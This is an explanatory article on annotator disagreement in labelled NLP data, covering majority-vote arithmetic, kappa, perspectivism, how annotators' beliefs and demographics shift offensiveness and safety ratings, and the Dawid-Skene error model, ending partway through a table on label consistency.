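# Modelling annotator disagreement and perspective in training data

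## What does a single label leave out when annotators disagree?

Most systems that classify text or images learn from examples labelled by people, called annotators, who might for instance rate how offensive a comment is. Annotators often disagree, and the usual practice is to combine their answers into one label per example and discard the individual answers. Over roughly the past decade, a growing number of researchers have treated the disagreement as information. They work mostly on subjects such as hate speech and the safety of chatbot replies, where an annotator's background and beliefs may explain part of the disagreement. They study how to record differences of judgment, how to build models that predict them, and whether it helps to tell a model who the annotator is.

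### From guidelines to gold label

Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues (2024), in *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing*, divide the making of a labelled dataset into six steps. The builders select the data, define the phenomenon they want to capture, and list the permitted labels with guidelines for applying them. Several annotators then label the data. The builders measure how far the annotators agree, and finally they aggregate, combining the labels on each example into one gold label that later users of the dataset treat as correct. Developers train a model on some gold labels and test it against others that they held back. Some projects aggregate by averaging ratings or letting an expert settle disputes, but majority vote is the most common method. It is also the fastest and cheapest, as Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) point out in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn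 in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*.

Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) published the individual votes for part of the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, so readers can see what a single label leaves out. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, they classify each pair by whether the second sentence is definitely true given the first (entailment), definitely false (contradiction), or possibly true (neutral). About a tenth of the pairs received five labels, one from the worker who wrote the pair and four from other people. Any label with at least three votes became the pair's gold label.

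One pair consists of "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella." A dataset can store the five answers to it in three forms:

| Form | What the dataset stores |
|---|---|
| Disaggregated labels | neutral, neutral, entailment, contradiction, neutral |
| Soft label | neutral 0.6, entailment 0.2, contradiction 0.2 |
| Gold label | neutral |

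Neutral is probably the best single label for the costume example, since the costume might be a pirate's, and the vote for contradiction may well be a mistake. But the gold label doesn't record that the annotators disagreed. A pair about a soccer game, which all five annotators labelled entailment, also gets a single gold label, so a model trained only on gold labels gets no information about which of the two labels was disputed. Disaggregated labels would keep every annotator's answer, and a soft label would keep the share of annotators who chose each answer.

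This loss happens fairly often, even on a task this dry. The five annotators were unanimous on 58% of the pairs, and 11% of individual labels did not match a gold label. On 2% of pairs, no answer reached three votes. Bowman and colleagues left those pairs, which divided people most evenly, out of both training and testing.

A soft label repairs some of this but doesn't record who voted which way. Suppose two comments each get three votes out of five for "offensive". If the same two people dissented both times, and dissent on every other comment about the same subject, they may well hold a settled view. If the dissenters change from comment to comment, chance is a more likely explanation. Checking this requires individual labels and a code that identifies each annotator. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*,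 find four levels of openness among published datasets. Most release only the gold label. Some release the distribution of votes, some give each annotator's labels anonymously, and a few add information about the annotators themselves. A builder who keeps the individual labels can produce a gold label from them at any time, but a user who receives only the gold label cannot recover the individual labels.

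### The arithmetic of majority vote

Suppose that 13% of a large annotator pool belongs to some group, and that a project draws five annotators at random for each comment. Members of the group can outvote the others only if they fill at least three of the five places. The chance of that is the sum of three binomial terms:

- exactly three members: 10 × 0.13³ × 0.87² ≈ 0.0166
- exactly four members: 5 × 0.13⁴ × 0.87 ≈ 0.0012
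- five members: 0.13⁵ ≈ 0.00004

The total is about 1.8%. The chance that a panel includes at least one group member is 1 − 0.87⁵, or about 50%. So if everyone in the group reads a certain phrase as a slur and nobody else does, about half of the panels will contain a vote for "offensive", but fewer than 2 in 100 will produce it as the gold label.

Adding annotators makes a majority-vote label less likely to reflect a minority group's view. The group has a majority on 4.6% of three-person panels and about 0.1% of eleven-person panels. Builders add annotators because larger panels cancel out random errors, but they cancel out a consistent minority view in the same way.

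The 1.8% figure rests on the extreme assumption that nobody outside the group shares its view. If one in ten of the other annotators shares it, the view wins about 7% of panels, and if one in five does, about 17%. Even then, a comment that offends the entire group and a fifth of everybody else will usually enter the dataset as inoffensive.

### Why disagreement counted against the data

Builders normally check agreement before they aggregate. The plain percentage of matching labels is a poor guide, because two people who label at random will also match some of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

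kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects observed agreement for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) works through a case in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. They agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so observed agreement is 0.7. One annotator chose "statement" 30 times and the other 40 times. If each had assigned labels at random at those rates, both would have chosen "statement" with probability 0.3 × 0.4 and "request" with probability 0.7 × 0.6, giving an expected agreement of 0.54. Kappa is therefore (0.7 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, well below the 0.67 threshold the field had come to accept. The correction matters most when one label dominates.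 If 95% of utterances are statements, two annotators guessing at those rates would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be worse than chance.

Artstein and Poesio also treat low agreement as a problem because, they argue, inconsistency means that either some annotators are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the data. This overlooks the possibility that two people both understand the scheme, apply it with care, and still differ. Artstein and Poesio do warn that high agreement does not prove the labels correct, since two observers of the same event may share a prejudice. In practice, this warning had less influence than the threshold. Bowman and colleagues reported an overall kappa of 0.70 (in a version for more than two annotators) and only 0.60 for the neutral label. They acknowledged that some of the disagreement probably came from real uncertainty in the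 task, but still took the overall rate as a sign of good data.

When agreement is the measure of quality, dataset builders have a reason to raise it artificially. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) gives an example from a 2002 project on extracting relations from text, whose guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky has come somewhere to escape the chaos in the nation's capital counts as evidence that she is located in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree on an answer that few readers would give without it. Recruiting annotators who think alike would also raise kappa, and readers could not tell from the score that this had happened.

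Prabhakaran and colleagues computed kappa between each annotator and the majority label, across eight tasks in three datasets, to see whom that label represents. For joy, the majority label matched most annotators about equally well. For disgust, 27 of 82 annotators had a kappa below 0.3 with it, and for positive or negative sentiment, more than 450 of 1,481 annotators had similarly low agreement. Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that some of these annotators may have worked carelessly, but in the sentiment data, Black annotators also agreed with the majority slightly less on average than white annotators did (0.37 against 0.42).

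Experts also disagree with one another. Cabitza and colleagues describe a study in which 13 radiologists diagnosed 427 images. If the majority diagnosis had been used as the gold label, every radiologist would have disagreed with it on at least 11% of the images.

### Text, task and annotator

Aroyo and Welty trace disagreement to a sign, the thing it refers to, and the person who interprets it, which are the three corners of an old diagram from the study of meaning. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, still uses much the same division, calling the parts data, task and annotator.

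The text may support more than one reading. Aroyo and Welty asked crowd workers which medical relation a sentence expresses between two highlighted terms. Every worker chose "treats" for a sentence calling antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus. The votes split between "treats" and "prevents" for a sentence about people using DDT against the insects that carry typhus during the Second World War, when antibiotics were in short supply. A reader can infer from the mention of the shortage that antibiotics treat typhus, but the sentence doesn't explicitly state it.

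In other cases, annotators disagree because the task is unclear, even though the text is clear. Bowman and colleagues discuss a pair of sentences, one reporting that a boat sank in the Pacific and the other that a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same sinking but are compatible if they describe two, so annotators need to be told which to assume. Bowman and colleagues dealt with most such cases by building their pairs from photo captions, so that annotators would take both sentences as descriptions of a single scene.

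Labels can also differ because of who the annotator is. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which students and members of vulnerable communities in Chicago labelled Twitter posts from those communities for aggression. The community members, who knew the context of the posts, marked more of them as aggressive. Munir and colleagues attribute this to a wish to protect their own neighbourhoods.

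These sources of disagreement overlap. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 people. Some annotators called a reply unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of objecting to something harmful the user had said. The instructions did not specify whether changing the subject was good enough, which is a fault in the task. But whoever rewrites the instructions has to decide whether it is good enough, and people may differ on that because of their values. Majority vote treats disagreement the same way whether it comes from an ambiguous sentence, a missing instruction, a conflict of values or a careless click.

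### From noise to perspectivism

For a long time, the main alternative to a simple majority vote was a better method of finding the one right answer. Xu and Jurgens date this line of work to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which assumes that each example has a single hidden true label and estimates how often each annotator gets it wrong. Such a model can give a reliable annotator more weight than an erratic one, but it does not allow for legitimate disagreement between annotators.

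Aroyo and Welty rejected seven "myths" of annotation, beginning with the beliefs that every example has one correct interpretation and that disagreement is bad. They argued that disagreement is "not noise but signal", and proposed giving each sentence to many workers and keeping the vote counts. In one of their sentences, all 13 votes went to the same relation, while in the next, 12 votes were spread over five options. A system could then give the clear sentence more weight in training and penalize errors on the unclear one less. They found that the overall pattern of votes stabilized only at around 15 workers per sentence, so a soft label from five people is a rough estimate.

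Their larger claim that truth is entirely relative outside mathematics goes far beyond this evidence, and the method does not depend on it. They mainly wanted to find unclear sentences and categories, rather than study social perspective. They still labelled a worker low quality if that worker consistently disagreed with the crowd and resembled no other worker, which could describe the only worker who held a minority view.

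Cabitza and colleagues turned the argument into a programme and named it perspectivism. It holds that differing labels on subjective tasks can all be valid, and that builders should keep and model them. They also extend this view to tasks usually treated as objective, such as medical diagnosis. In the weak form of perspectivism, builders collect many labels on each example but may still reduce them to one at the end, hoping for a better-founded gold label. In the strong form, they keep all the labels through training and evaluation. The difference is large in practice, because a weakly perspectivist project can publish a dataset that looks just like a traditional one. If the project chooses each label by simple majority, the 1.8% calculation applies to it in full.

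In 2024, Frenda and colleagues surveyed 37 publications of this kind, along with two public competitions on learning from disagreement and a dedicated workshop. Ordinary practice has changed much less. Munir and colleagues, who reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025, still call majority vote the standard way to resolve disagreement. One reason is that a content filter must either remove a comment or leave it up. Oesterling and colleagues describe the same practice in AI safety work, where human labels help train, reward and evaluate models.

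## How much do an annotator's identity and beliefs change the labels?

Annotators with different backgrounds and beliefs label some texts differently, but the size of the difference depends heavily on what they are judging. The most detailed evidence concerns offensive posts. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies that measured US annotators' beliefs as well as their race, gender and politics.

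### Beliefs and ratings of racist posts

In the first study, 641 workers from Amazon's crowd-work platform, Mechanical Turk, rated the same 15 posts. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five were in African American English (a set of dialects common among, but not limited to, Black speakers), and five contained swearwords. No post belonged to more than one category. For each post, the workers rated how offensive it seemed to them, how offensive it could seem to anyone, and how racist it was. Sap and colleagues averaged the two offensiveness answers into one score.

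The annotators then answered questions about themselves, including questionnaires on seven attitudes. Sap and colleagues measured what the paper calls racist beliefs with the Modern Racism Scale of 1986, on which people rate their agreement with statements such as "Racial minorities are getting too demanding in their push for equal rights." The table gives the correlation between each attitude and an annotator's average rating of the five anti-Black posts. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance in those ratings that is associated with the attitude.

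| Annotator's attitude | Correlation with offensiveness ratings | Share of variance | Correlation with racism ratings | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 26% | −0.57 | 33% |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 20% | 0.53 | 28% |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | 16% | −0.47 | 22% |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 14% | 0.44 | 19% |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 14% | −0.44 | 19% |
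| Empathy | 0.29 | 8% | 0.29 | 8% |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | 4% | −0.24 | 6% |
| Belief in "correct" English | −0.15 | 2% | −0.17 | 3% |

These effects are large for research on attitudes, but they describe differences between annotators' averages over five posts. Averaging removes much of the random variation in individual ratings. Beliefs would probably account for a smaller share of the variation in the individual ratings that make up a dataset.

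The shares also overlap, so they cannot be added up. Conservatism and racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.70. The three correlations between conservatism, racist beliefs and offensiveness ratings imply that, among annotators with the same score for racist beliefs, the correlation between conservatism and offensiveness ratings shrinks from −0.37 to about −0.02. Among annotators with the same politics, racist beliefs still have a correlation of about −0.38 with offensiveness ratings. In this sample, then, conservatism added almost nothing to the prediction of an annotator's ratings once their racist beliefs were known. The two measures are hard to separate completely, though, because some statements on the racist beliefs scale, such as the claim that discrimination is no longer a problem in the United States, are also politically disputed.

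An annotator's race mattered much less. Black annotators gave the anti-Black posts an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5, and white annotators gave them 3.59. That gap is 0.3 standard deviations, and it accounts for about 1% of the variance in a pool that was 13% Black. The two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they rated the posts. Women's ratings were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than men's on both questions.

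The second study was closer to the way builders usually make datasets. Its 173 annotators rated 571 posts, each of which got two ratings from white conservatives, two from white liberals and two from Black annotators. Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs again gave anti-Black posts lower ratings, but the association was weaker, with regression coefficients of −0.13 for offensiveness and −0.19 for racism. These coefficients are not correlations, so squaring them does not give a share of variance. Politics, gender and race had no significant effect on the ratings of these posts. The second study measured each attitude with a single question, which adds noise. The first study had also selected its 15 posts strictly, requiring three research assistants to agree on the category of each one. Either difference could explain the weaker results, so the figures in the table are best read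 as an upper range.

### Dialect and swearing

In the first study, the posts in African American English contained no insults or slurs. One advises cutting people off to save the space for somebody who will benefit. Hardly anything about the annotators predicted their ratings of these posts. Annotators who scored higher on racist beliefs rated the posts as slightly more racist, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variance. Sap and colleagues had expected white annotators to find the dialect more offensive than Black annotators did, but found no significant difference.

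In the larger set, conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more offensive (coefficient 0.14) and more racist (0.21). Many of these posts also contained swearwords or slurs, so the annotators may have been reacting to the words more than the dialect. When Sap and colleagues looked only at posts containing a reclaimed form of the n-word, the coefficient for racism ratings rose to 0.47. Black speakers often use the word among themselves without hostility, so a model trained on labels from annotators who always treat it as racist may learn to flag ordinary conversation between Black users.

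Swearing produced a clearer pattern. The five vulgar posts in the first study had harmless content, such as a complaint about mosquito bites. Traditionalist annotators found them more offensive (correlation 0.25), as did conservatives (0.17) and people who believe in correct English (0.11).

More conservative annotators therefore tended to give lower ratings to anti-Black posts and higher ratings to swearing. In a dataset with both kinds of post, these differences would partly cancel out, so conservatives and liberals could have the same average rating while disagreeing about which posts are offensive. A small difference between two groups' average ratings is weak evidence that the groups label posts alike.

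### How ideology could affect a label

The correlations on anti-Black posts may be strong because some annotators agree with the posts. One post reads "I don't get government benefits just for being white", and the Modern Racism Scale includes a statement that minorities have recently gained more economically than they deserve. Someone who agrees with that statement is unlikely to be offended by the post. To the extent that this explains the correlations, Sap and colleagues measured annotators' opinions on race twice, once with the scale and once with the ratings of posts.

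Beliefs about free speech could also affect labels. The people who most valued free speech rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, even though the free-speech questionnaire mostly asks what people should be allowed to say, not how offensive it is. A person can find a post vile and still want the platform to leave it up. Beliefs about harm seem to explain most of the link between free-speech support and offensiveness ratings. Supporters of free offensive speech tended to doubt that hate speech hurts anyone (a correlation of −0.68). The correlation between free-speech support and offensiveness ratings is −0.39 across all annotators, but about −0.14 among those with the same view of the harm.

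Supporters of free speech gave lower ratings to only some of the posts, which does not fit the explanation that they are harder to offend in general. In the first study they rated swearing and dialect no differently from other annotators, and in the second they rated posts in African American English as *more* racist.

For vulgar posts, beliefs about tradition and correct language seem to explain the differences in ratings, since swearing breaks a convention about how to speak. Conservatives were more traditionalist on average (0.53). Among equally traditionalist annotators, the correlation between conservatism and the ratings of vulgar posts drops to about 0.05. Political leaning thus appears to be a proxy for several beliefs, which shift labels in different directions depending on the text.

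These findings are all correlations from one pool of American crowd workers, who answered the attitude questions after rating the posts. Rating five racist posts may have influenced their answers about racism. Changing people's beliefs, or at least reminding them of different beliefs before they start rating, would better test whether beliefs affect ratings.

### Whose ratings Perspective API matched

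Developers train toxicity detectors on human ratings, so a detector may match some people's judgments better than others'. Sap and colleagues checked this for Perspective API, a widely used commercial tool that scores text for toxicity. They collected its scores for the 571 posts in October 2021, so their results apply to the tool as it was then. For each attitude, they divided the annotators into those above and below the mean, and calculated how closely each group's ratings followed the tool's scores.

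On anti-Black posts, the tool's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the racism ratings of annotators who scored high on racist beliefs, and 0.17 with those of annotators who scored low. Sap and colleagues treat this as one of their most salient results, but the evidence is weak. The difference just misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056), and none of the other 19 comparisons on anti-Black posts came close. Both correlations are also low, so the scores did not closely match either group's ratings. Limited variation in the ratings could also explain the difference. If annotators who score low on racist beliefs rate nearly all such posts as very racist, their ratings vary too little for any tool's scores to correlate strongly with them.

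The evidence is better for posts in African American English. Perspective API's scores followed women's racism ratings more closely than men's (a difference of 0.22), and those of people who believe in correct English more closely than those of people who don't (0.14). The difference between white and Black annotators, 0.08, was not significant. Across all types of post and all attitudes, 13 of 80 comparisons fell below the 0.05 threshold, compared with about four expected by chance alone. The tool probably matched some groups of annotators better than others, but Sap and colleagues rightly call the exercise a pilot, and it can't establish with much confidence which groups those were.

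### Annotators rating comments about their own group

Race might matter more when a comment concerns the annotator's own group. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) recruited three pools of annotators in the United States, one identifying as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool identifying as neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of the same 25,500 news comments. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the rest mentioned neither.

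The average differences were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool. For identity attacks (hateful comments that target someone's identity), the control pool's odds were 0.91 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.94 times those of the African American pool. If the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments identity attacks, a ratio of 0.91 means the control pool would call about 9% identity attacks. Threats showed the widest gap, with ratios of 0.82 and 0.71 respectively. The control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to call a comment an insult. With 382,500 sets of ratings, even tiny differences become statistically significant.

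These ratios cover all 25,500 comments, including those that mention neither group, so they don't isolate how people rate attacks on their own group. They also average over disagreements that run in both directions. The control pool's mean toxicity rating differed from the African American pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments, and from the LGBTQ pool's for the same share. One commenter remarked that a news story had failed to mention that the killer was Black and the victims white. All five African American raters called this toxic, and none of the control raters did. Another commenter wrote sarcastically that a man was not brown enough for anyone to label him a terrorist. All the control raters called this toxic, and none of the African American raters did. The control raters may have missed a familiar insinuation in the first comment and failed to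 see that the sarcasm in the second was aimed at racism.

Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the greatest disagreement, so they are not typical. Even two panels of five from the same pool would sometimes differ by a full point. But the recruitment procedure may have hidden some real differences. Candidates had to match an answer key on at least 75% of 50 test questions, and the recruiting company took the highest scorers. The test left out ambiguous examples about the two groups, but it still favoured people who shared the test writers' idea of toxicity.

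Goyal and colleagues then trained the same kind of model on each pool's labels. They measured how often each model scored a toxic text above a non-toxic one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, the model from the LGBTQ pool did best (0.79, against 0.75 for the control pool and 0.71 for the African American pool). On news comments like those in the training data, it did worst (0.87, against 0.90 and 0.91). Small differences in average ratings led to measurably different models, but neither specialized pool's model beat the control pool's on both tests.

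### Race, age and education in broader samples

Specialized pools are good for studying particular groups, but they don't show how much groups differ in the general population. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) collected the POPQUORN dataset from a pool of 1,484 annotators that matched the US population in sex, age and race. It covers four tasks: rating the offensiveness of Reddit comments, answering questions about a passage, rewriting emails to be more polite, and rating the politeness of emails.

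Pei and Jurgens had 262 people each rate the offensiveness of 50 comments from 1 to 5, then estimated the effect of each annotator characteristic while holding the comment and the other characteristics constant. Black annotators rated comments 0.29 points higher than white annotators did, close to the gap of 0.26 that Sap and colleagues found for anti-Black posts. Hispanic annotators rated comments 0.30 points lower than white annotators did. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Ratings did not differ significantly by education or between women and men.

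The significance tests behind these results overstate their certainty. Pei and Jurgens allowed for some comments being worse than others, but not for some annotators being stricter than others, so 50 ratings from one strict person count almost like ratings from 50 strict people. If stable differences between annotators made up a tenth of the variance that remains once the comment is held constant, the true standard errors would be about 2.4 times the published ones. The difference between Black and Asian annotators (0.18 points, with a published standard error of 0.045) would then no longer be significant, though the estimates may still be about right. The result for gender is less affected. Even with the larger standard error, a gap between men and women of much more than a tenth of a point would be unlikely.

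Pei and Jurgens also compared their ratings with the same comments' scores in an older dataset. White annotators' average ratings correlated at 0.66 with the old scores, and Black and Asian annotators' averages at about 0.4. Pei and Jurgens conclude that the older dataset probably reflects the views of white annotators. The conclusion may be true, but this comparison is poor evidence for it. Each comment had about nine ratings, and in a sample that matches the US population, only about one would come from a Black annotator. An average of several people's ratings is less noisy than one person's rating, so it would correlate more strongly with the old scores even if the groups held identical views.

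Having every annotator rate every item avoids some of these problems. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected the safety ratings of chatbot conversations that Oesterling and colleagues later studied. They recruited raters in the United States and aimed for equal numbers in each of 12 combinations of age group and race. After they removed 19 raters for careless work, every conversation had 104 ratings, so differences between groups could not come from rating different conversations.

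Aroyo and colleagues report that some demographic characteristics influenced safety judgments more than others. Which group had the most internal agreement depends on the measure. Latine raters agreed most on a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, while white raters agreed most when measured by how many chose their group's most popular answer. Professional experience also seems to have mattered a good deal. In-house safety experts disagreed with the majority of the crowd on 34% of the conversations, including 30% of all conversations where the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe".

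### Region and moral values

Most of this work compares groups within the United States, but *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) recruited 4,309 people from 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, to rate the offensiveness of 4,554 English social media comments. The participants also completed a questionnaire on six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity. Davani and colleagues used the answers to sort participants into six clusters with similar values, which let them compare how well region and moral values explain the ratings.

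For each group, they divided the agreement among its members by the agreement between its members and everyone else. A ratio above 1 means that the group has a somewhat shared view. Six of the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1, with the highest in Sub-Saharan Africa (1.36) and North America (1.31). Among the moral clusters, one had the highest ratio of any group (1.46), four had ratios close to 1, and the cluster that endorsed the moral statements least had a ratio of 0.75, so its members agreed with outsiders more than with one another.

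Xu and Jurgens write in their survey that moral values influence judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background does. The D3CODE figures do not clearly support that ranking, since people from the same region shared a view more consistently than people in the same moral cluster. However, the six clusters summarize a 36-item questionnaire crudely, and individual values might predict ratings better. Region and moral values are also hard to separate, because most people in the cluster that endorsed all six values came from the Indian cultural sphere, Sub-Saharan Africa and the Arab countries.

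The ratios can make the groups sound more united than they were. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, North Americans scored 0.14 with each other and 0.11 with people from other regions. No region's internal agreement was above 0.14. Davani and colleagues chose many comments that earlier annotators had disputed, which lowers agreement everywhere. Even so, two North Americans disagreed with each other almost as much as either did with someone from another continent, and a regional average would be a poor guide to any one person's rating.

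Annotators from different regions disagreed most about comments that mention a social group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion. Most annotators in four regions (North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries) found a comment complaining about transgender athletes and students offensive, while most in the other four did not. Some of these majorities may be based on as few as three people, so a new sample could easily change the split on any single comment.

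### Tasks other than offensiveness

Outside offensive content, gender in particular predicts little. *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, by Biester, Sharma and colleagues, compared men's and women's labels in four existing datasets. The annotators had rated the emotions in news headlines, the similarity of pairs of words, the sentiment of posts about age, and whether the author of a text is committed to the truth of a statement (a form of natural language inference). To judge whether a difference could be chance, Biester and colleagues shuffled the annotators' genders up to 10,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed more than the real ones.

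Biester and colleagues found a significant difference between men's and women's labels only for sentiment (p = 0.021). Men chose "somewhat positive" and "somewhat negative" more often, while women more often chose the neutral and extreme answers. For word similarity, the difference narrowly missed significance, even though the dataset included word pairs that men and women tend to associate differently. Biester and colleagues also tested whether annotators agreed more with their own gender than with the other, and found no significant difference on any task.

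Some of these null results are stronger evidence than others. The sentiment data had almost 1,500 annotators, and the word similarity and inference data had several hundred each, so large differences would probably have shown up. Only three men and three women annotated the headlines. Six people can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so it is nearly impossible to tell a gender difference from one person's habits. The single positive result is also weaker than its p-value suggests. For the three tasks with fixed rating scales, Biester and colleagues looked at charts of the ratings and then tested the difference they had noticed, which makes a chance finding more likely.

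Other characteristics matter on some of these less contentious tasks. In POPQUORN, people with a college degree rated the politeness of the same email 0.15 points lower than people with only a high school education, while women rated it just 0.04 points lower than men. Black annotators rated it 0.19 points higher than Asian annotators. On the reading questions, annotators with a graduate degree scored 0.06 higher on a 0-to-1 measure of accuracy. This last result is a difference in skill, so demographic differences in labels are not always differences of perspective.

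Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, studied how people identify arguments in a text. They found differences between demographic groups that task complexity did not explain, and attributed them to group characteristics that sociologists had already described. In *P1SCO* (2026), annotators labelled the social dimensions of comments from Reddit, YouTube and Instagram, and could give a comment several labels. Men, people under 25 and US nationals tended to assign more labels than others. Men and women also differed in which labels they favoured, more so on Reddit and YouTube than on Instagram. Some of these differences may only reflect how readily people assign labels. Political leaning also affects labels in tasks other than toxicity, at least when the subject is politics. Biester and colleagues cite earlier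 work in which annotators' ideology affected how they judged the ideology of a text.

The best-supported effects come from annotators' beliefs about what they are judging. Beliefs about race accounted for a quarter to a third of the variance in average ratings of anti-Black posts, and conservatism for 14% to 19%, though the larger set of posts suggests that ordinary datasets would show weaker links. Differences by race and age in offensiveness ratings are mostly around 0.3 points or less on a five-point scale. Gender has a small effect on some judgments of prejudice and little or none on most other tasks. A dataset builder who records only race, gender and age will miss the attributes with the strongest known link to the labels.

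## How can a difference of perspective be told apart from a mistake?

Annotators' beliefs and backgrounds shift their labels on average, but an average doesn't show whether a particular dissenting label is a considered judgment or a slip. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) allows for annotators giving different labels for valid reasons, and treats a label given for an invalid reason as an error. The 1979 model, which estimates a single hidden true label, can't represent this distinction.

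### One hidden truth

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the right answers. The data came from anaesthetists who had rated the health of 45 patients before surgery. If the patients' true categories were known, each anaesthetist's error rates could be found by counting, and if the error rates were known, Bayes' rule would give the probable true categories. Dawid and Skene knew neither, so they guessed one, used it to estimate the other, and alternated until the estimates settled.

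Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the probability of all the observed labels as:

Pr(labels) = ∏ᵢ Σₖ πₖ ∏ⱼ θⱼ(yᵢⱼ | k)

Here yᵢⱼ is the label that annotator j gave to example i, and πₖ is the share of examples whose true label is k. The term θⱼ(y | k) is the chance that annotator j answers y when the truth is k, so each annotator has a table of error rates. The formula multiplies these chances across annotators, sums the results over all possible true labels, and multiplies across examples. Alternating between the two estimates raises this probability until it stops improving.

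Suppose three annotators label 16 posts. A and B find friendly posts in African American English offensive, while C, who speaks the dialect, does not. A and B also each mislabel one post by accident.

| Posts | Number | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly posts in dialect | 4 | offensive | offensive | not |
| Insults | 3 | offensive | offensive | offensive |
| Insult that B overlooks | 1 | offensive | not | offensive |
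| Harmless posts | 7 | not | not | not |
| Harmless post that A misreads | 1 | offensive | not | not |

The starting guess, from majority vote, is that eight posts are offensive (the dialect posts and the insults) and eight are not. The next step is to count how often each annotator matched that guess. With so few posts, some rates would be exactly 0 or 1, which Pullin and colleagues describe as a common and implausible result of the method. Adding one imaginary answer of each kind to every count avoids this.

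| Annotator | Calls an offensive post offensive | Calls an inoffensive post offensive |
|---|---|---|
| A | (8 + 1) / 10 = 0.9 | (1 + 1) / 10 = 0.2 |
| B | (7 + 1) / 10 = 0.8 | (0 + 1) / 10 = 0.1 |
| C | (4 + 1) / 10 = 0.5 | (0 + 1) / 10 = 0.1 |

C now has the record of someone who misses half of all offensive posts. The last step of the round is to recalculate the labels from these rates. For a dialect post, which A and B called offensive and C did not:

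- offensive: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.18
- not offensive: 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009

The probability that the post is offensive is 0.18 / 0.189, or about 95%, although only two of the three annotators called it offensive. Further rounds change little, with the dialect posts settling at about 94% and C's detection rate at 0.47. C's votes on other posts also count for less. B and C both called the last post in the table harmless, but the method still gives it a probability of about 42% of being offensive.

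The calculation uses only the labels, so it does not take into account that all four of C's "errors" are dialect posts. A careless annotator who overlooked four insults would get exactly the same error rates. The method also assumes, as *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states, that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If A and B both tend to read the dialect as hostile, their votes are closer to one piece of evidence, but the formula counts them as two. If the annotators had been two dialect speakers and one outsider, the same calculation would have found the outsider prone to false alarms.

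Dawid and Skene's method can still improve on a majority vote when the task has a right answer. In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), Passonneau and Carpenter give an example where two weak annotators choose a rare category and a stronger annotator chooses another. The rare category's probability is only 11%, despite its majority. They also show that an annotator who answers without regard to the truth has no effect on the result. But the method rates annotators by how well their labels predict other annotators' labels, so a lone dissenter with a sound reading can't get a good rating from the disputed posts.

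This matters more when builders use such scores to remove annotators. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three filters for careless workers on relatively subjective tasks. One was MACE, which descends from the 1979 model and estimates how often each annotator answers without trying. Most careless workers had label distributions similar to those of good annotators, and those who could be reliably identified mostly answered in fixed patterns. Heavy filtering risked removing honest people with minority opinions. Removal can also cost them money. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites research in which annotation managers often treated all low-agreement labels as errors and refused to pay for them.

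### Asking the same person twice

Annotators who label the same item twice should repeat a settled view more often than a slip. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowd workers label 50 items from each of four datasets, then label them again two weeks later. Overall, the workers repeated their own answer 74.2% of the time.

| Task | Agreement between two people | Agreement of one person with their earlier answer |
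|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
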